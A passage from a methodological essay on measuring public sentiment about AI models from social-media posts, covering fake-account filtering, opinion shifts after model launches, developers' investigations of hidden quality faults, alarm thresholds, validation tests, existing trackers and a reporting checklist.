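Much social-media advertising is unlabeled. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) examined over 100 million Twitter posts about 268 brands from 2014 to 2021. They estimated that 96% of sponsored posts didn't disclose the sponsorship, or at least 82% using a deliberately cautious method. A filter based on disclosures would have caught between 4% and 18% of the advertising. About 770,000 posts had a disclosure, so the estimates also imply that between 3.5% and 18% of the posts left after filtering were advertising.

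These figures are uncertain because a program identified hidden advertising by its resemblance to labelled advertising, and nobody could confirm that the posts were paid for. The brands studied were also known to use sponsored posts. Human reviewers couldn't easily replace the program, as many people in the researchers' survey couldn't recognise sponsored posts without a label. Following shortened links to their destination is more objective. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts that used Urban Legend's tracking address, though most had nothing to do with AI.

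Duplicate detection is used to find accounts that share a script. A simple version splits each post into overlapping runs of, say, three words, then divides the number of runs that two posts share by the number of distinct runs in the two posts combined. If each post has 20 runs and they share 15, the similarity is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. The analyst can read every group of posts above a chosen threshold and count it as one author if the posts look coordinated. This would probably have flagged the six accounts that defended Huang. It won't flag posts from a language model told to write 100 different versions, and it can wrongly flag people who are all repeating the same joke.

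Account age and history are harder to fake at short notice. An analyst might require an account to be at least 90 days old and to have posted about something other than AI. But the network that defended Nvidia seems to have spent years working for various clients, so many of its accounts might meet both requirements.

Strict limits on account age also remove genuine new users, which can distort the score more than the manipulation does. Suppose that 300 of Larch 2's 2,000 genuine authors have new accounts, and that 210 of those 300 are positive, perhaps because they joined to share something that had impressed them. The age limit removes all 300, along with 80 of the 100 coordinated accounts. That leaves 810 positive authors out of 1,720, or 47.1%, which is 2.9 points too low. Without the filter, the score was 2.4 points too high.

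An analyst can limit the influence of new accounts without excluding them. If they normally make up 5% of authors, the analyst can weight them to 5% every week, even if a launch brings in three times as many. But a successful product also attracts real newcomers, so this rule will give their opinions too little weight when they are most numerous. Publishing the new accounts' score separately helps.

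If the analyst chooses a fixed panel of accounts before a launch, someone who creates 100 accounts afterward gains nothing, because none of them are on the panel. But if 5% of the accounts the analyst chose from were fake, about 5% of the panel will be too. The panel's membership also has to stay secret, or a developer could offer its members free subscriptions. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the score, so an independent auditor may need access to the membership list.

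Whichever filters the analyst uses, they should publish each model's score with and without the suspect posts, and the number of posts removed. For Larch 2, the two scores would be 52.4% and 47.1%. If Quill 5 scores 40% both ways, Larch 2 leads whether or not the suspect posts are counted. If Quill 5 scores 50% both ways, Larch 2 leads only when they are counted, and the analyst should not name a winner. The analyst should also set the filtering rules before seeing which model they help, because it is tempting to look for fake accounts only among people who disagree with you.

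## Reading changes after launches and hidden faults

Tracking one model's score over time avoids some of the problems of ranking different models, because much of the selection bias cancels when an analyst subtracts one month's score from the next.

In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 users, one in 100 satisfied users and one in 20 dissatisfied users posted, giving 8 positive posts and 10 negative ones. About 56% of posts were negative, although only 20% of users were dissatisfied. If 50 more users become dissatisfied, the expected counts are 7.5 positive posts and 12.5 negative ones, or 62.5% negative. The negative share of posts rises by about 7 percentage points, while the share of dissatisfied users rises by 5. The posts greatly overstate how many users are dissatisfied, but they show the direction of the change and roughly its size.

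This works only while people's readiness to post stays the same. If nobody changes their mind but a popular complaint makes dissatisfied users twice as likely to post, the analyst sees 8 positive posts and 20 negative ones. That is 71% negative, a much bigger rise than the real loss of satisfaction produced. Launches and faults can change both what people think and how readily they post about it.

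### How opinion moved after launches

Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured how opinion on Reddit changed around 35 model releases, using their 668,063 posts from 20 forums. Over the whole period, from October 2022 to December 2025, 38% of the posts they labelled for sentiment were negative and 20% were positive, so a net sentiment of −18 would be ordinary for a new model on these forums.

Their release windows ranged from 25 days on each side of the launch for DeepSeek to 131 days for xAI. The length usually matched the shortest gap between two of the company's releases, to limit overlap with other launches. A post could be about any of the company's models, so the Claude 4 figures describe opinion of Anthropic's models in general before and after Claude 4 came out. The table gives the changes in percentage points for seven of the releases.

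| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

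Claude 4 had the most favourable shift of all 35 releases, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code had been available only as a limited preview until Anthropic opened it to the public together with Claude 4. The researchers read 100 posts from before the launch on themes that later became rarer, and 100 posts from after it on themes that had become more common. Claude Code came up in 13 of the earlier posts and 64 of the later ones. Choosing posts by theme exaggerates that contrast, but many people were clearly praising the new tool as well as the new model. Complaints and questions about price and limits also became more common.

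The shift in opinion after GPT-5's launch also had several causes. Posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 points and posts about removed features by 6.8. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, and the router between models had failed on the first day, so some of the anger was about a product decision and some about a temporary fault. Opinion partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mainly because those complaints became less common, with posts about removed features falling by 9.2 points.

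DeepSeek R1 had the worst shift in sentiment, largely because it was so popular. Posts about DeepSeek's models increased nineteenfold, and many came from people who wanted to use R1 but kept getting error messages. Others complained that it refused to answer politically sensitive questions or deleted its answers. But posts comparing R1 with other models also became more common, and this theme had a larger share of praise than any other that grew.

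The arrival of so many newcomers could have produced a shift like this even if no existing user had changed their mind. Suppose, using invented shares, that 25% of the 119 earlier posts were negative. After the launch, the same regulars write another 119 posts, again 25% negative, and newcomers write 2,134, of which 42% are negative. The overall negative share rises from 25% to 41%, close to the actual rise. An analyst with a panel can check for this by scoring people who posted in both periods separately from newcomers. Because there were so few earlier posts, R1's 16-point rise also has a margin of error of about eight points.

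The topics people discuss can change even when the sentiment score doesn't. GPT-4o's launch had no statistically significant effect on sentiment, but the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest change in any theme in the study. OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most people couldn't use yet. Many people were asking when they would get them, and the labelling prompt defined questions as neutral unless the poster also reported a good or bad experience.

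The theme figures are less reliable than the sentiment figures. To save computing, the researchers divided the posts into 365 batches, had a language model find themes in each batch separately, and scored each post only on its own batch's themes. They counted no posts about coding productivity in the 55 days before Claude 4, which is hard to believe because programmers were already using Claude. More likely, the earlier posts on that theme were in batches where the language model had given it another name.

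Rahimzadeh and colleagues found a statistically significant shift for 17 of the 35 releases, when chance alone would produce about two. However, their tests treat repeated posts by one person and bursts of posts about one event as independent, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. The shifts for GPT-5 and Claude 4 are probably too large to be due to chance. Longer trends also explain little of these two shifts. OpenAI's negative share was rising by about 0.12 points a week and Anthropic's was falling by about 0.13, which would account for roughly one point of each shift.

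Labelling errors probably made the shifts look smaller than they were. If the labeller's error rates stay constant, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That factor is about 0.85 for this labeller's negative labels, so GPT-5's observed rise of 10.3 points corresponds to a true rise of about 12.

The researchers also note that Reddit users are not typical, that some posts may be AI-written, and that the study leaves out posts consisting only of images or video. Long windows can also smooth out short reactions. Some changes after the launch of Google's Gemini 2.5 lasted only a few weeks, but Google's window was 104 days. That window also included a replacement version of the model, Google's annual conference and a change to free access, so the shift measured for Gemini 2.5 reflects these events as well as the launch.

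### What developers found when they investigated complaints

When a fault is hidden, the analyst doesn't know which date to use to divide the posts into before and after. The best evidence that complaints can reveal such faults comes from three cases in which a developer investigated the complaints and published its findings. Two were at Anthropic. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. The table lists the causes.

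| Cause | Dates | Models | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, when the fix began | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 | Not published |
| Error in choosing the next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |
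| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Most Claude Code users |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Not published |

In August 2025, users reported problems with Claude well before Anthropic identified the cause. Early in the month, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for it to open an investigation. Anthropic admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

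On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers caused many more requests to go to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but nobody immediately connected them to the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

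User reports were more useful once Anthropic knew what to look for. It found the error in how Haiku 3.5, a small model, chose the next word, and fixed it on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same error, and undid the change on that model too.

These faults probably explain part of the rise in negative posts after Claude 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August, the day the server error began. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a fault in Opus 4.1 and to new weekly usage limits. They date the fault to 28–31 August, but Anthropic dated it to 25–28 August, for a total of 56.5 hours, in a notice that Willison (2025) reproduced at the time in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. That is about 4% of the 55-day window, so this fault alone can hardly account for a 6.4-point rise, although complaints about it may have continued after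 it ended.

The effects of the usage limits are hard to separate from those of the faults. Anthropic announced the limits about two weeks before the launch and introduced them about three weeks after it, so people complained about them in both halves of the window. Scoring reliability separately from price and limits would help if people describe what happened clearly enough.

The same faults also made the next launch look better. Claude 4.5 came out exactly 55 days after Claude 4.1, so the posts after the first launch are also the posts before the second. The 7.7-point fall in the negative share after Claude 4.5 is therefore measured against a period that included all three faults. Over the two launches together, the negative share fell by only 1.3 points. An analyst who finds a large improvement should check whether the earlier period was unusually bad.

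The complaints of spring 2026 were about Claude Code and two related products, not the underlying models. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default effort setting because at the higher setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic reversed the decision after users said they would rather wait, a preference that no benchmark could have settled.

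A bug caused the loss of earlier reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning at every later step, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

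The instruction to keep answers short had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the investigation. Because each of the three changes affected different people at different times, their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says user feedback sent through the product and specific, reproducible examples posted online allowed it to find and fix the problems.

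InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an especially detailed report by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

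OpenAI's investigation of Codex, its programming agent, had a less clear result. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, reports that public complaints had been rising around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. Neither OpenAI's main product metrics nor its staff's own use immediately showed a problem. A group of engineers then spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes.

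They found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Codex also became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions used this feature. When the agent failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated it, which caused problems if the process was interrupted. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also tested different software versions, web search and two months of changes to the model's instructions, and found no decline that could explain the complaints.

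Tibo attributes part of the decline to changes in how people used Codex, including more complicated setups with more external tools. So a long-standing user could have been right that Codex was working less well for them, even if the same task would have gone as well as before in a fresh, simple session. Such complaints are useful to someone deciding whether to buy Codex, but they don't show that OpenAI had released a weaker model.

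In all three cases, people complained before the developer's ordinary checks had found the problem. This is a strong argument for collecting complaints but a weaker one for a sentiment score, because the engineers were reading individual reports, many of them sent privately, and published no score that changed at the right time. The cases are also a biased sample, because a developer has more reason to publish an investigation that found a fault than one that found nothing. No one has counted the waves of complaints where no fault was found. Willison wrote about the Opus fault in August 2025 because it was real, and noted that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

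The complaints also didn't show what was causing the problems. Codex users said tasks were taking much longer, but OpenAI measured an improvement in response times. In a few of the sessions engineers examined, the agent was retrying failed steps and waiting longer each time. Critics have suspected Anthropic of making its models worse when demand is high to save money. Anthropic denies ever doing so and attributes the 2025 faults solely to infrastructure bugs. Outsiders can't fully check that denial, and users couldn't have told from a bad answer whether it came from a bug or a deliberate reduction in quality.

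### How large a fault has to be

An analyst could set an alarm that goes off when complaints rise by more than chance would explain. In an invented example, the analyst reads reports about Larch 2 from 400 different authors a day, and 30% of the reports are normally negative. The standard error of the daily share is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400), or 2.3 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off when the negative share reaches about 36.9%, which is 6.9 points above normal.

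Suppose that a fault affects 16% of authors and raises their chance of complaining from 30% to 70%. The overall negative share rises by 0.16 × 40 = 6.4 points, just short of the threshold. Random variation would push the measured share over the threshold on only about 42% of days, so the analyst would probably miss the fault on its first day. Pooling two days gives 800 authors, which lowers the standard error to 1.6 points and the threshold to 4.9 points. The fault still adds 6.4 points, so the chance of an alarm rises to about 82%.

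If the fault affects only 0.8% of authors, it adds 0.3 points. The analyst would need posts from about 185,000 authors, or more than 15 months of data, before three standard errors fell to 0.3 points. A score like this would not have detected Anthropic's server error in early August 2025, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Waiting for more data would not have helped much, because the fix began within a month.

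The share of requests a fault affects is only a rough guide to the share of authors it affects. The server error never affected more than 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but it affected about 30% of Claude Code users over the whole period. If a similar fault reached 30% of Larch 2's authors and gave most of them a single poor answer, it might raise their chance of complaining by only 5 percentage points, and so raise the negative share by 1.5 points. The same number of poor answers might produce more complaints if a few people each got several in a row.

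Analysts can detect some small faults by counting posts that mention a particular symptom. When a fault corrupted some of Claude's output in August 2025, a few people who had written in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The Codex bug that switched languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but OpenAI could link it to users' reports because the symptom was so odd. A fault that affected 0.25% of authors would raise Larch 2's negative share by only 0.1 points. But suppose one author in 10,000 normally mentions an answer in the wrong language. With 2,800 authors a week, the analyst would expect about one such post a month. If everyone affected by the fault mentioned it, there would be seven a week.

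The labelling guide should therefore leave room for a short description of what went wrong. Someone also has to read these descriptions, because an analyst can't set up a count in advance for a symptom nobody has seen.

### False alarms and imitation

If chance were the only source of variation, a score with a threshold of three standard errors would give a false alarm about once every two years. An analyst who tracks five aspects of ten models has 50 scores and would get a false alarm about every two weeks. The analyst can easily dismiss some of these when the score returns to normal the next day, but waiting also delays the response to a real fault.

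Real scores also vary for reasons other than chance. Programmers may post less at weekends, and a news story can bring in people who rarely discuss models. If Larch 2's daily negative share typically varied by 4 points instead of 2.3, the alarm at 6.9 points would go off about once every three or four weeks without any fault. The analyst should therefore base the threshold on how much the score varied over several ordinary months. However, three times 4 points would put the threshold at 12, and a one-day alarm would then usually miss a fault that adds 6.4 points. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more faults unless the analyst also collects more posts or finds the cause of the variation.

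Complaints can also spread by imitation. Every model sometimes gives bad answers, and most people ignore them. But after reading a popular post claiming that Larch 2 has become worse, they may see their next bad answer as further evidence and post about it. Some users expect a decline before one could have happened. When Claude Opus 4.1 came out, one user, in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' paraphrase, advised others to save everything "so you have proof when they quietly make it worse". Users who expect a decline will probably find an example eventually.

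The timing of complaints can help distinguish imitation from a real fault. If many people described the same problem before a popular post about it appeared, they can't have got the idea from that post. If nearly all the complaints came afterwards and repeat its wording, imitation is more likely, although a popular post about a real fault would also prompt others to report it. Concrete symptoms are better evidence than general disappointment, because a user who has read that Claude feels dumber may start to agree but is unlikely to imagine Thai characters in an answer.

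How people accessed the model can be an even better clue. In August 2025, the server error affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, at most 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The 2026 faults did not affect developers who connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models. People who use an unaffected route read the same forums as everyone else, so if their complaints rise as much as those of affected users, imitation or a general change of mood is a likely cause. Few posts mention the route, so an analyst may have to ask the people who wrote them.

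Sentiment about other models provides a further check. If complaints about Larch 2, Quill 5 and Fern 3 all rise on the same day, the analyst should suspect the collection program, the labeller or a news story before suspecting three separate faults. This check can fail when one model's fault makes people praise its rivals, or when several products run on the same cloud service.

An analyst also needs a dated list of launches, outages, price changes, new limits and developer notices to compare with the score. For example, on 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported that the company was investigating a potential issue affecting three of its services for developers. If complaints about that model had jumped the same morning, the issue would have been a possible cause. But a notice like this shows only when the developer announced the problem, and the fault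 may have started hours or weeks earlier.

Complaints that continue after a fix are especially easy to misread. After Anthropic reported that it had dealt with the Opus 4.1 fault, some users insisted that Claude Code was still worse and accused the company of denying it. They may have been copying one another or noticing ordinary mistakes more. They may also have been right, since the server error and the corrupted output were still affecting Sonnet 4 in early September. InfoQ reports that some users also felt "gaslit" in 2026, when Anthropic's first response implied that nothing was wrong.

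When the alarm goes off, an analyst can report that complaints about Larch 2 rose on Tuesday and describe what people say went wrong and which versions and products they name. To say that Larch Labs has made the model worse, the analyst needs other evidence, such as rerunning the same prompts and comparing the answers with ones saved before the rise.

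## Testing the signal and reporting it

An analyst can sample, label and correct the data carefully and still produce a score that is useless for evaluating a model. The analyst can test the score by comparing it with something already known. Researchers in three other fields have done this with online data, and the results were mostly discouraging.

### Elections, influenza and drug side effects

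In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan et al. (2010) collected 104,003 tweets that named German parties or politicians in the weeks before the 2009 federal election. They compared six parties' shares of mentions with their shares of the vote. The two differed by an average of 1.65 percentage points, not much worse than the opinion polls, even though 4% of the users wrote more than 40% of the tweets. The forecast used only the number of mentions, not their sentiment.

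Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the exercise with their own tweets and got an even smaller error, 1.51 points. Then they added the Pirate Party, which had many supporters online and which the first study had left out. It had 34.8% of the mentions and 2.1% of the votes, and the average error rose above 9 points. The error also depended on the dates chosen. With the original six parties, it rose to 2.13 points when they counted tweets up to election day instead of stopping eight days earlier, and to 3.34 when they counted only tweets from 17 to 19 September.

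Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter*, applied the same mention-counting method and a sentiment-based one to six US Senate races. Each method picked three of the six winners, the average expected from coin tosses. The mean error was 17.1 points for mentions and 7.6 for sentiment, while professional polls are usually off by 2 or 3. In Massachusetts, Martha Coakley had 54% of the mentions before election day but lost to Scott Brown. Brown got 70% of the mentions after the election, so a count that combined both periods would have matched the result almost perfectly.

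An analyst should therefore write down which models, dates and search terms to include before looking at the figures the score has to match. A small model with a devoted following on one forum could easily be overrepresented in the data, as the Pirate Party was.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate US flu activity from people's searches, did well at first and failed later. According to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks, Google compared 50 million common searches with CDC figures on flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. Early reports put its accuracy at 97%. But with so many candidates, some will match by luck. If a useless search had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting that well, about 50 useless searches would fit.

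Google updated its Flu Trends model in September 2009, during the swine flu pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, 2011). But by February 2013 the model was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, *The Parable of Google Flu*, 2014). Lazer writes that the model overshot by 130% at that winter's peak and that its estimates had been much too high for three years. News about flu had probably prompted searches by people who didn't have it. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Posting habits, platforms and labelling models also change, so analysts have to keep repeating the tests after a sentiment signal passes them.

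The third precedent is WEB-RADR, a project that tested whether posts on Twitter and Facebook could reveal drug side effects. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues report the results for 75 drugs in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (2018). For the main test, they searched 4.3 million posts from 2012 to 2015 for drugs and symptoms that appeared together unusually often, then checked the results against 200 known safety problems. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranks a real side effect above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53, while VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of case reports, scored between 0.64 and 0.69. At best, the posts gave early warning of 16% of the problems, compared with 33% for VigiBase. A second test, against 62 changes to American drug labels, gave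 similar results.

*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a later review of 60 studies, criticizes WEB-RADR for finding side effects mainly by matching strings of text, which was crude even then. Today's language models would probably do better. WEB-RADR's design is still worth copying because it compared posts with the existing alternative and included cases where there was nothing to find. Those cases are needed to measure how often users complain when nothing is wrong, which can't be learned from a list of faults they complained about.

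### Five tests

| Test | Data needed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with blind votes and surveys | Vote scores for about ten models, and repeated random-sample surveys of their users | A ranking no closer to the votes than a random order, or changes that differ from the survey's by more than the margins of error |
| Response to known faults | Dates of confirmed faults, and many ordinary weeks | Alarms about as common in ordinary weeks as during faults |
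| Indifference to company news | Dates of news that left the product unchanged | The ability score repeatedly leaves its usual range |
| Prediction of later use | Use or cancellations in the months after each score | Past use predicts future use just as well without the signal |
| Added accuracy | Benchmark scores, sentiment and a later outcome for 20 or more launches | Adding sentiment to the benchmarks doesn't reduce the error on launches left out of the fitting |

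Blind votes don't reflect price or limits, so the analyst should compare them with the ability score rather than the overall score. The comparison also needs more than a few models, because with only three, a meaningless score has a one-in-six chance of putting them in the same order as the votes. With ten models, a meaningless score would reach a rank correlation of 0.56 or higher with the votes only about one time in 20.

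An analyst can check the overall score against a survey, provided they choose the survey in advance. A constant gap between the two does little harm, so the check compares changes. In an invented example, a survey of 1,000 Larch 2 users gives a net satisfaction of +40 in spring and +38 in autumn, while net sentiment rises from −10 to +5. The survey's change has a margin of about 7 points, and the signal's has a margin of, say, 4. The two changes differ by 17 points, about twice the combined margin of 8, so the signal has failed the check.

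Testing whether the signal responds to faults is harder because there are few faults to test on. The six causes that Anthropic confirmed fall into two periods, and OpenAI's Codex investigation adds a third. A signal with only a 50% chance of raising an alarm in each period would still catch all three one time in eight. Complaints also helped the developers find these faults, which makes the test too easy. Faults that a developer found through its own monitoring would make a fairer test.

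In a larger invented test, an alarm goes off in 4 of 6 weeks with a fault and in 10 of 46 ordinary weeks. If the 14 alarms had fallen at random, they would have caught at least four of the faults only about 4% of the time, so the signal passes. But 10 of the 14 alarms were false, so an alarm is enough reason to spend an hour checking for a fault, but not to claim there is one.

Suitable company news includes a political donation, a lawsuit or a resignation. New usage limits are unsuitable because they change what users experience. If the ability score normally stays within a given range 95% of the time, it should leave that range in about one of every 20 news events. Leaving it in three or more of ten events would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, and should count as failure.

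Sentiment can predict later use and still add nothing to benchmarks, because good models tend to get high benchmark scores, praise and customers. In the last test, the analyst therefore forecasts an outcome, such as the share of users who remain after 90 days, once from benchmarks alone and once from benchmarks and sentiment together. The forecasts must be for launches that the analyst didn't use to fit the formula, since an extra variable nearly always improves the fit to old data. There is some reason to expect sentiment to help, because Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with slightly out-of-date CDC figures, and recalibrating it regularly, gave better estimates than either source alone.

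### Sentiment in developers' prompts

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) provides some evidence from inside Google on the link between sentiment and later use. It studied 372 randomly chosen developers who had made more than ten requests to the company's internal coding assistant. They wrote about 36,000 prompts over nine weeks in spring 2025. A Gemini model rated the sentiment of every prompt that followed an answer, since replies such as "thanks, that fixed it" or "this doesn't work" show what the developer thought of that answer. The model rated pasted error messages as negative, so the researchers had it separate out the developer's own words and rate only those words.

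About 7% of all prompts were negative and 1% positive. The developers had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on only 0.6% of answers, so prompts supplied more than 13 times as many opinions. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.72. The automatic labels matched the labels they settled on 75% of the time overall, 85% for negative prompts and 69% for positive ones. The labelling program may have missed many opinions, because it marked about three quarters of all prompts neutral. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, it missed more opinions than it found.

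Nam and colleagues then compared each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether that developer used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which was statistically significant but weak. If 80% of developers came back overall, a correlation of that size between the happier and unhappier halves would mean that about 86% of the happier half returned and 74% of the unhappier half. Developers who didn't return had more negative scores, but also more widely spread ones. Part of that spread may arise because people who are drifting away write fewer prompts, and an average of a few prompts varies more. Someone may also stop using a coding assistant because their project has ended.

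The result might not carry over to public posts. Users have to write another prompt to get a wrong answer fixed but can stop after a right one. That would explain why negative prompts outnumbered positive ones by seven to one, when the ratio in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' Reddit data was about two to one. Posting takes extra effort whether the post is praise or complaint, and the audience may enjoy a good joke more than a fair assessment. People who post have often read other people's opinions first. They also discuss prices and the company, which matter to someone deciding whether to cancel but seldom come up while debugging.

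Prompts have much less selection bias than posts, because everyone who uses the assistant writes them. But only the developer can read them, so outsiders have to rely on posts. An outsider could test the link between posts and later use by asking a panel every few months which models they still use or pay for. A correlation near zero would mean that sentiment doesn't predict cancellations, though it might still help find faults.

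### Four existing trackers

The trackers in the table differ widely in how much they disclose. Pulsar's *ChatGPT ad vs Claude Ad test* (2026) and Brand24's *What is Claude AI Used For?* (2026) come from companies that sell social-media monitoring. *ChatGPT US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive* was coursework material at the University of Wisconsin. The fourth, *State of the Art of Coding Models, According to Hacker News Commenters*, is a hobby project by yunusabd (2026).

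| Tracker | Sample | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar | Over 130,000 conversations about ChatGPT and Claude advertising, February to May 2026. Search terms not given | Automatic, method not given | No rate. Admits one kind of mistake |
| Brand24 | 774,000 mentions of Claude, January and February 2026, including news | Positive, neutral or negative, method not given | No rate |
| *ChatGPT US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive* | Posts matching a published search, January 2024 to August 2026 | Automatic, from a commercial tool | No rate. Warns that labels need checking |
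| yunusabd | Comments on popular Hacker News posts about language models or coding | Automatic, with the rated comments in a public spreadsheet | No rate |

None of the four gives results for any of the five tests, and none separates first-hand reports from everything else in its main score.

Pulsar's subject is advertising, so its chart can't be used to rank the models, though a hurried reader might mistake it for a ranking. Two of the eight most visible "positive voices" on ChatGPT are posts by OpenAI. Others praise Anthropic for mocking OpenAI, and Pulsar acknowledges that its classifier counts these as positive for ChatGPT. The figures also conflict. The weekly table gives ChatGPT a net sentiment of +4.2 for the week of 12 April and +16.6 for the next, but in the text Pulsar reports that it reached 49.3% by mid-April, without explaining the difference.

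The company-news test matters because news about a company can shift sentiment scores even when the model hasn't changed. In Brand24's data, Claude Code had 2.56 positive mentions for every negative one, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had 0.16. Net sentiment, calculated from Brand24's percentages, was about +19 for Claude Code and −9 for the dispute. If mentions of the dispute grew from none to a quarter of a sample otherwise about Claude Code, the overall score would fall from +19 to about +12.

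Other Brand24 figures are hard to interpret. Brand24 describes Claude Code as 52% of all mentions, but Claude Code's 227,600 mentions are only 29% of the 774,000 total. Elsewhere, Brand24 applies the 52% only to mentions that the program had sorted into topics, but then the dispute's 10,700 mentions should be about 2%, not the stated 7%. Brand24 also says in a heading that sentiment was positive "until February", but its published growth rates imply that net sentiment was about +14 in January and still positive in February, at about +10.

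*ChatGPT US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive* discloses the most of the four about its methods and limits. It lists its search terms and states that its records are neither unique people nor a probability sample. It also reports that one page of the tool shows a net sentiment of −9% and another +45%, and it uses the first until someone can reconcile them. The −9% doesn't match the reported shares of 32% positive and 38% negative, which differ by −6 points. The tool may have left out neutral posts, because dividing −6 by the 70% of posts that were positive or negative gives about −9%.

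yunusabd's program reads the 200 most popular Hacker News posts each day and looks for opinions of coding models in the comments. When a comment mentioned only "Opus", the program credited it to "Opus Latest", which confused readers, and yunusabd said this category would probably go. One commenter put the total at fewer than 300 mentions. Spread over ten models, that would be 30 each, with a margin of about 18 points on an evenly split share. But readers can check the ratings for themselves. When somebody complained that a model was missing, yunusabd looked it up and found that its only mention in the data was by the person complaining.

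### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find each of the following on one page. The entries are for an invented monthly score.

| Item | Example for Larch 2 |
|---|---|
| Population | People who pay to use Larch 2 for programming and post in English |
| Sample | Panel of 2,000 Reddit and X accounts, chosen before launch |
| Period | 1 to 31 October, each post read after seven days |
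| Counts | 5,200 posts, of which 1,400 were first-hand reports by 800 authors |
| Exclusions | 40 more authors with ties to Larch Labs or suspiciously similar wording. Net sentiment with them: +17 |
| Labels | Labelling guide, prompt, and the labeller's name, version and maker |
| Labelling errors | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.92 for negative reports, from 300 hand-labelled posts. Positive reports listed separately |
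| Score | 45% positive, 30% negative, 25% neutral. Net sentiment +15, each author counted once, corrected for labelling errors |
| Aspects | Ability +32 (600 authors), price and limits −36 (200 authors) |
| Margin of error | 8 points either way, from resampling authors and the hand-labelled posts |
| Selection bias | −10 to +41 if satisfied users are between twice and half as likely to post as everyone else |
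| Events | New usage limits on 14 October |
| Tests | Passed on blind votes and company news, failed on later use, others not yet run |
| Changes and interests | No change of method since September. Paid for by a software buyers' association |

### Rules of use

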